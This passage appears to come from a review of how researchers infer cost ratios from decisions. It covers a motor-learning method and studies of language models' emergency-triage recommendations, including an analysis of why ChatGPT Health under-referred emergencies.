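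To consider such explanations, the learner has to calculate the best movement for many combinations of beliefs, errors and costs, usually without a simple formula. The paper's solution is to train a neural network to find the best movement for a wide range of these combinations. Training took ten minutes. The network then replaces the slow calculation, and the method can find which combinations fit a person's movements. For a typical set of 60 trials, it produced 20,000 plausible combinations in about ten seconds.

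In three experiments with people, the inferred losses explained common patterns such as falling short of the target. Earlier simulations with this method showed that the experimenter may have to vary how clearly people can see the target to separate their losses from their expectations. This is easy in a laboratory, but the losses people reveal in such a task may have little to do with those they apply at work.

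### Asking language models for beliefs and decisions

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) inferred cost ratios for emergency triage much as the earlier study of language models' diagnoses did. They used separate queries to ask each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and for a recommendation, so that neither answer could affect the other.

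One study tested language models on 1,248 variants of cases that doctors had written. When the prompt didn't mention costs, models from the GPT, Claude and DeepSeek families gave moderate to strong priority to avoiding missed emergencies. The strength of that priority varied substantially between models and with how much reasoning a model did before answering, so a hospital couldn't easily have guessed it in advance.

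The researchers also told the models which cost ratio to use. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed the instruction closely over most of the range of ratios. GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning and DeepSeek models with reasoning turned off hardly changed. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved toward the requested ratio but not far enough, especially when it was 0.1 or 100. In their earlier study of diagnosis, which used different models and tasks, Yamin and colleagues found that all the models struggled to adopt a loss function given in the prompt.

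The triage study also tries to explain the failures of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service criticised in an earlier evaluation. In a main set of 576 cases, the service recommended emergency care for only 48 percent of emergencies and about 10 percent of other cases. The paper attributes much of this to an implicit preference for avoiding unnecessary referrals, because the models it tested would rank a random emergency as riskier than a random non-emergency 95 to 99 percent of the time. Those models included GPT-5-mini, which reportedly powered the service.

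However, the error rates alone don't show such a preference. Only 64 of the 576 cases were emergencies, so the service referred about 31 emergencies and 51 other cases. About 37.5 percent of its referrals were emergencies, compared with 6.7 percent of the cases it didn't refer. If its beliefs were accurate for this set of cases, c would be between 0.067 and 0.375, which would mean it considered a missed emergency at least 1.7 times as bad as an unnecessary referral.

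The answer changes if "emergency" also includes cases that doctors judged urgent but weren't sure needed an emergency department. The last column of the table shows the result of the same calculation for both definitions. The error rates in the second row are the ones the paper gives for GPT-5-mini.

| What counts as an emergency | Emergencies referred | Other cases referred | Cost ratio if beliefs were accurate |
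|---|---|---|---|
| Clear need for immediate emergency care (64 of 576 cases) | 48% | 10% | 1.7 to 14 |
| Also urgent cases where doctors were unsure (640 of 1,248 cases) | 42% | 8% | 0.2 to 1.5 |

The two ranges don't overlap, although the error rates are similar. To infer a cost ratio from errors, we therefore need to know the system's detection target and the base rate it used. Asking for the model's own probabilities avoids some of this difficulty, as long as the model interprets the question the same way when it gives those probabilities and when it makes its decision.

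The effect of instructions is also hard to explain by priorities alone. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, it caught roughly 50 percent more emergencies than ChatGPT Health had, with no more unnecessary referrals. Lowering a system's threshold for referral would normally increase unnecessary referrals too. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than it could have using GPT-5-mini's probabilities, at the same rate of unnecessary referrals, and suggest that it may not have followed one consistent set of priorities. They also couldn't reproduce ChatGPT Health exactly, because the version in the earlier evaluation was no longer available and its instructions were secret.

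### What can each design show?

The studies differ mainly in how they deal with the expert's beliefs.

| Decisions | Where the beliefs come from | What the study finds about losses |
|---|---|---|
| Cervical screening | Estimated accuracy of each test | Cost ratio of at most 11.6, if the standard of care is optimal |
| Pneumonia diagnosis | A model of skill that fits diagnosis and miss rates | Average cost ratio of 6.7 |
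| Heart attack testing | Predicted risks, checked against later health | Mistaken beliefs, so one cost ratio is a poor explanation |
| Economic forecasts | The assumption that forecasters are rational | The relative loss from forecasts that are too high or too low |
| Triage by language models | The models' stated probabilities | Default priorities that differ between models |

We can't conclude from the cost ratios for cervical screening and pneumonia that one group of doctors is more cautious than the other, because an unnecessary treatment of the cervix is a different kind of harm from an unnecessary course of antibiotics.

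The cervical screening analysis is most useful for judging a policy, whatever losses doctors had in mind. The radiology study is better suited to explaining why doctors differ, because patients were assigned almost at random, so the doctors it compares saw similar cases. But the study can't distinguish a mistaken belief from a different ratio of losses when both would move a radiologist's threshold in the same way.

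Mullainathan and Obermeyer can detect some mistaken beliefs because they follow what happened to patients afterwards, but their method doesn't estimate what the doctors were trying to achieve. In the triage study, researchers measure stated beliefs directly and can change the instructions to see whether decisions change accordingly. Researchers could also ask doctors for both probabilities and decisions, but a doctor who has just put a patient's risk at 10 percent may remember that answer when deciding whether to treat.
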